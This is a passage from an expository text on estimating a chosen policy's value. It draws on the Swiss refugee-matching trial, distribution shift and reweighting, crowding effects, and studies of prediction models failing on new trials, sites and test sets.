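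The reply makes it less likely that the true gain is zero, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain. For the 2018 models with small locations pooled, the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 1 to 28 points.

### How an unreliable method can give a good answer

Boosted trees produced a very large false gain in the simulation but no clear optimism in the real data. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have under-predicted the benefits of good matches. Boosted trees limit each tree's size and contribution, which can pull high predictions down towards the average. The Bayesian models in the second data set also shrink estimates, and a shared model for small locations shrinks them further. Such models can capture enough of the differences between people to find a good assignment while still understating the assignment's value.

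This is possible, but it depends on how large the real differences are. Suppose the measured advantage of a match is the sum of a true advantage and noise, both normal with mean zero and the same variance. The true advantage is then, on average, half the measured one. If the model shrinks the measured advantage to 30%, its prediction is on average 40% too low. If there are no true differences, as in the simulation, the same prediction is entirely noise.

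The simulation and the reply are therefore compatible. Regularization does not guarantee a cautious estimate, and in the earlier ridge example it produced an estimated benefit where none existed. The Bayesian argument has a similar limit, since it works only if the prior reasonably describes how much locations differ in their effects on different people.

The two teams disagree less about the method than the titles of their papers suggest. In a later version of the critique, Bastani and colleagues wrote that the other team had developed its new estimates "to rigorously establish performance gains". Bastani and colleagues still advise against model-based evaluation, because an analyst with only the model's estimate cannot tell whether it is accurate.

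### The randomized trial

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) reported the first randomized trial of refugee matching. From January 2020 to June 2023, Swiss placement officers received a recommended canton for each eligible case. A random draw determined whether the recommendation came from the algorithm or from a procedure that picked an available place without using employment predictions. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method was used, and the officers followed about 97% of the recommendations. The two groups had separate but identical quotas for each canton and group of nationalities, so the algorithm could not raise employment by sending more people to stronger labour markets.

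The main outcome was the share of months in employment over the first three years. It averaged 22.3% in the control group and was 2.2 percentage points higher with the algorithm (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), a relative gain of about 10%.

To compare their result with the 2018 Swiss prediction, Bansak and colleagues use individual employment in the 36th month. The algorithm raised it by 4.6 percentage points (0.8 to 8.5), a little under half of the 11 points predicted in 2018. The relative gain was about 10% instead of 73%, mainly because 45% of the control group was employed, compared with 15% in the earlier data.

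The trial tested a different policy from the one behind the 2018 estimate, so the shortfall does not measure that estimate's optimism. The earlier algorithm could send more people of one nationality to cantons where they did well, which the trial's quotas prevented. It also placed a whole year's arrivals at once, while the trial had to place cases as they came. The trial's model used fewer characteristics, and its early versions relied on data from before the pandemic.

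A closer test compares the trial's results with the model's predictions for the same placements. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the main outcome, and the trial found 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7). This shows no sign of optimism, though the interval is consistent with a prediction almost 2 points too high. For 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic. They had warned in their analysis plan that the pandemic could weaken the predictions, but they had not specified a comparison by year, so focusing on the later cases may make the algorithm look somewhat better than it is. The 2.2-point estimate avoids this problem because it includes every year.

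The trial was also far more precise than an IPW estimate from the same number of past placements would have been. With 26 cantons and 2,156 adults, the formula above gives the IPW estimate a standard error of about 7 percentage points for employment in the 36th month. The trial's standard error was about 2 points because it compared all cases, not just those whose placement matched the algorithm's choice. The trial also captured what happened when officers overrode a recommendation, which a calculation from old records cannot do.

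No comparable trial has tested the US estimates, which concern employment after 90 days under different placement rules. The Swiss result makes it more plausible that matching would help in the US too, but an agency there should not plan on a gain of 13 points.

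## When the policy is used on other people or at a later time

A perfect split estimates a policy's value in the population that produced the data, but an organisation may want to use the policy in another city, or in the same city two years later. A difference between the population or period behind the data and the one where the policy will operate is a distribution shift. Write V(data) for the chosen policy's value in the old population and V(use) for its value in the new one. Then

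estimate − V(use) = [ estimate − V(data) ] + [ V(data) − V(use) ].

The gap between the estimate and V(data) is sampling error, which shrinks as the holdout grows. More data from the old population cannot reduce the gap between V(data) and V(use).

Suppose a policy raises outcomes by 0.10 for people under 40 and lowers them by 0.10 for everyone else. Under-40s make up 80% of the people in the data, so the policy's value there is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. In the city where the organisation wants to use the policy, they make up 40%, so its value is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.10 = −0.02. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a typical 95% confidence interval from 400 held-out people runs from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes the new city's value. With 40,000 people it runs from 0.05 to 0.07, so the analyst would be almost certain of a gain even though the policy would lower the average outcome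 in the new city.

### A different mix of people

In this example, each age group responds in the same way in both places and only the groups' shares differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift. An analyst who knows the age distribution in the new city can correct for it by giving each record the weight

w(x) = share of people with features x in the new population / their share in the data,

and averaging w(x) × y. Under-40s get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older people a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 3 × 0.10 = −0.02, the correct value. If the data are logged decisions, the analyst multiplies this weight by the IPW weight.

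Reweighting reduces precision. Here it halves the effective sample size, so the standard error with 400 people rises from 0.05 to 0.071. If older people made up only 2% of the data, each would have a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 22. If the data contained no older people, reweighting could not correct for their absence. For this reason, *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz, 2026) requires that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of joining the trial. The analyst also needs to know which features influence both who took part and how well the treatment works. A feature that changes the effect but doesn't affect participation needs no adjustment.

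A doubly robust version, like the one Guerdan and colleagues use for human ratings, depends less on getting the weights exactly right. It averages a model's predictions f(x) over the new population, then adds the weighted average of the prediction errors, y − f(x), from the old population.

The analyst can also reweight the data used to choose the policy. In the example, this would favour treating only under-40s, which is worth 0.04 in the new city.

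### A different response to the policy

Reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded features respond alike in both places. Suppose older people in the new city lose 0.20 instead of 0.10. The policy's value there is then −0.08, but the reweighted estimate is still −0.02, and the error cannot be detected from the old data. A difference in how people with the same features respond is called conditional shift or concept drift.

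Recorded features often explain little of the difference between places. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. They used each site's result to predict the others', adjusting for features such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the other site's estimate less than 95% of the time, and in some cases the adjustment made this worse because it understated the remaining uncertainty. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

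Jin and colleagues did find that the unexplained shift, measured in standard deviations, was usually smaller than the typical shift in the recorded features. An analyst can use this pattern to bound the policy's value. If the share of under-40s falls from 80% to 78%, that feature moves by 0.05 standard deviations. If the average outcome can shift by up to the same amount, the policy's value is between 0.006 and 0.106, before sampling error. If the share falls to 40%, the feature moves by a full standard deviation and the range is too wide to be useful. The pattern comes from projects whose researchers tried to keep conditions alike, and Jin and colleagues do not expect it to hold where recruitment changes, for example from students to middle-aged people.

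Effects can also change over time in the same place. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a trial would have found at another date by learning the influence of time from other trials, either repetitions of the same trial or different trials that share an arm. In a large archive of headline tests, using a shared arm was much more precise, but it was biased when the influence of time depended on the delay between treatment and measurement. Repeated trials came closer to the truth. Both approaches require experiments from more than one date.

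### Changes that the policy itself causes

Some effects appear only when many people receive the policy. Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and a training course helps those who take it get hired ahead of the others. In an experiment that trains half of them, 60% of the trained people and 40% of the others find work, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points. If everyone takes the course, there are still only 50 jobs, so the gain is zero. The experimental estimate would be right only if one person's training did not affect another's outcome, and an estimate from a holdout in the same experiment has the same error.

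People may also change their behaviour once they understand the rule. If a shop sends discounts to customers who leave items in their online basket, some customers will start doing so on purpose. A log from before the policy contains few such customers, and reweighting the log cannot add more.

### Why selection favours local advantages

A policy can have the highest estimate because it works well everywhere, because of chance, or because it suits the population that the data came from. Sample splitting removes only the effect of chance. An advantage specific to the original population is real there, so a holdout from that population will also show it.

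Suppose ten policies are equally good on average across many sites, but their values at any one site vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. With unlimited data from one site, the analyst picks the policy that is best there, and its value is 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.077 higher at that site than at a typical one. For someone who will use the policy elsewhere, this local advantage acts like the shared bias described earlier. With data from ten sites, much of the local variation averages out, and the advantage falls to 0.024. Adding more people at the same sites would not reduce it further.

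The choice of where to experiment can have a similar effect. Shonchoy (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, used data from South Asia to compare ways of choosing sites whose results will guide policy elsewhere. Choosing the sites with the largest expected effects led to large losses compared with the best choice of sites, and so did choosing sites at random.

The same caution applies to rules learned from past experiments. Chou and colleagues estimated their rule's gain from Netflix's past tests, so the estimate holds for future tests only to the extent that they resemble the past ones.

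### Models that failed on other clinical trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested how well predictions carry over between trials of antipsychotic drugs, using data on 1,513 people with schizophrenia. The data came from five international trials, including one with teenagers and one with older adults. Their models used 217 variables to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

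| Test data | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used for fitting | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in another trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the trial left out, after fitting on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

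Cross-validation removed much of the overfitting, but more than half of the remaining advantage over chance disappeared in other trials. Part of that drop may be optimism rather than distribution shift, because the researchers picked the best of 400 settings using the same folds that produced the 0.60.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the data lacked important information such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depended on each trial's procedures. A model fitted to one trial cannot estimate the effect of a procedure that was the same for everyone in that trial.

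Other psychiatric models have done better. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* developed models of antipsychotic response in two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. The models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% within the groups and 64% to 66% when each was applied to the other group. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, found that a five-variable model predicted depression severity in nine external samples, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.73. Their task was easier because they mainly predicted current severity, not response to treatment.

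All three studies evaluated predictions, not the value of a policy. A model may correctly predict who will recover in a new hospital without identifying the best treatment for each patient.

### New test sets for image recognition

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, and by 3 to 15 points on a new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

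Sampling error could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop. Reuse of the old test set was also an unlikely cause, because the newest models had the most opportunity to overfit it but lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were somewhat harder to classify.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to how the researchers had built and scored the new test set. They had matched old and new photographs by the share of annotators who accepted each label, measured with about ten annotators per photograph. The new candidates had lower acceptance rates on average, so high measured rates among them were often inflated by chance, as in the optimizer's curse. With 40 fresh annotators per photograph, the average rate was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for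 the new one. Correcting for this difference reduced the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found that photographs with more than one correct label also contributed to the drop. About 48% of the new photographs had several correct labels, compared with 16% of the old ones, but the usual score accepts only one. Accepting any correct label reduced the drop across 315 models from 6–14 points to 0–11 points. The size of this effect is uncertain, because an earlier study of 1,000 photographs from each set estimated the shares at 34% and 30% respectively.

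The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new photographs, so someone choosing a model by its old score would still have chosen well, though they would have overestimated its performance. Larger shifts can change the ranking as well as the scores. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found only a few changes in ranking on the rebuilt test set, but substantial changes on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object.

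### Random splits compared with later periods and new sites

Recent studies have compared random splits with more demanding tests. *RainCheck* (2026) predicted rainfall in Bangladesh, and *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* diagnosed respiratory infections at seven Chinese hospitals. Accuracy fell much less in two other medical studies. *A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* tested a later period, and *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* left out one hospital at a time. In the table, R² is the share of variation that a model explains, and a negative value means the model does worse than predicting the average.

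| Prediction | Measure | Original population | Later period | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, from station and date only | R² | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Respiratory infections | AUC | 0.770 | not tested | 0.684 |
| Adverse outcomes in older adults | AUC | 0.826 | 0.819 | not tested |
| Deaths from lung cancer | AUC | 0.769 (patients used for fitting) | not tested | 0.753 |

The small losses are weaker evidence of stability than they look. The later period in the study of older adults had only 172 people, so its AUC could be as low as 0.77. The seven Chinese hospitals were in one province and followed the same protocol, so hospitals elsewhere might differ more.

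A gap in performance between a random split and a later period can come from the dependence between parts described earlier, as well as from distribution shift. Rain often falls at many stations on the same day, so a random split lets a flexible model learn from some stations which dates were wet and use this at the others. Testing on a later period removes this leak but also adds any real change over time, so the size of the gap does not show how much each cause contributes.

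The kind of split can also change which model looks best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models of a Canadian ship's fuel use. When the researchers tested the models on the last 20% of the records instead of a random 20%, the ranking of the two model families reversed. Repeating the random split with ten seeds could not have revealed this, because every such split tests the models under conditions that also appear in the training data.

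### How to check a policy for a new place or period

The analyst can start by holding out data that differ from the rest in the way the new setting will. This means holding out whole sites if the policy will be used at new sites, and the latest period if it will be used later at the same sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that a split that puts data from every site in both parts cannot support a claim about a new site. *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients* uses both tests. Its models were developed on patients admitted to four centres up to 2022, then tested on later patients at those centres and on patients at a fifth centre that had been left out of development.

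Testing a policy at held-out sites can show the effects of changes in both the mix of people and their response, but only as far as the available sites vary. Suppose a frozen policy's estimated gains at eight large held-out sites average 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If gains are roughly normally distributed across sites, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain at such sites is 0.02 to 0.10. The 95% prediction interval for one further site is −0.07 to 0.19, so the policy could easily do harm there. With three sites and the same average and standard deviation, the prediction interval would be −0.19 to 0.31.

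Testing a policy on the latest period reveals only changes that have already happened, and it means the most recent data can't be used to choose the policy. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), random validation splits improved later performance as much on average as carefully designed time-based splits, but their results were much less stable. A random split can therefore be good enough for tuning a model, as long as the final evaluation uses a later period.

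The next step is to reweight the held-out records to match the new population and report the effective sample size. A large change in the estimate shows that the recorded mix of people matters, but even if the estimate barely changes, people in the new population may still respond differently to the policy.

The analyst should then calculate the policy's value under a range of plausible shifts. The table shows these values for the example with two age groups, with different shares of under-40s and also with an effect on everyone treated that is 0.03 lower than in the data.

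| Share of under-40s | Treat everyone, same effects | Treat everyone, effects 0.03 lower | Treat only under-40s, effects 0.03 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.056 |
| 60% | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.042 |
| 40% | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.028 |

Treating everyone does harm in three of these six cases, whereas treating only under-40s helps in all six. Such a table shows which changes would reverse the decision, but not how likely they are, and it covers only the changes the analyst thought to include. A range wide enough to be safe can also be too wide to be useful. Jin and colleagues found that worst-case intervals contained the truth often enough but were too wide. An organisation that has not yet run its experiment can prepare for shifts when it chooses its sites. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a method for making this choice, with worst-case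 guarantees.

The most direct check is a new randomized test of the chosen policy in the place where the organisation will use it. The test compares the frozen policy with current practice, so the result reflects the combined effect of differences in the mix of people, how they respond and how staff apply the policy. The result is free of optimism unless the organisation runs the test in several cities and reports only the best result.

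The new test needs enough people to detect the expected gain. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the true gain is 0.06, the test needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant gain. To detect crowding, the organisation must assign whole towns or markets to the policy instead of individuals, and the number of towns or markets then limits the precision.

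Even this test measures the policy's value only while the test runs. In the Swiss refugee trial, for example, the estimated effect was much larger for later placements than for those made during the pandemic. An organisation that expects conditions to change can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old policy after the launch and repeat the comparison at regular intervals.
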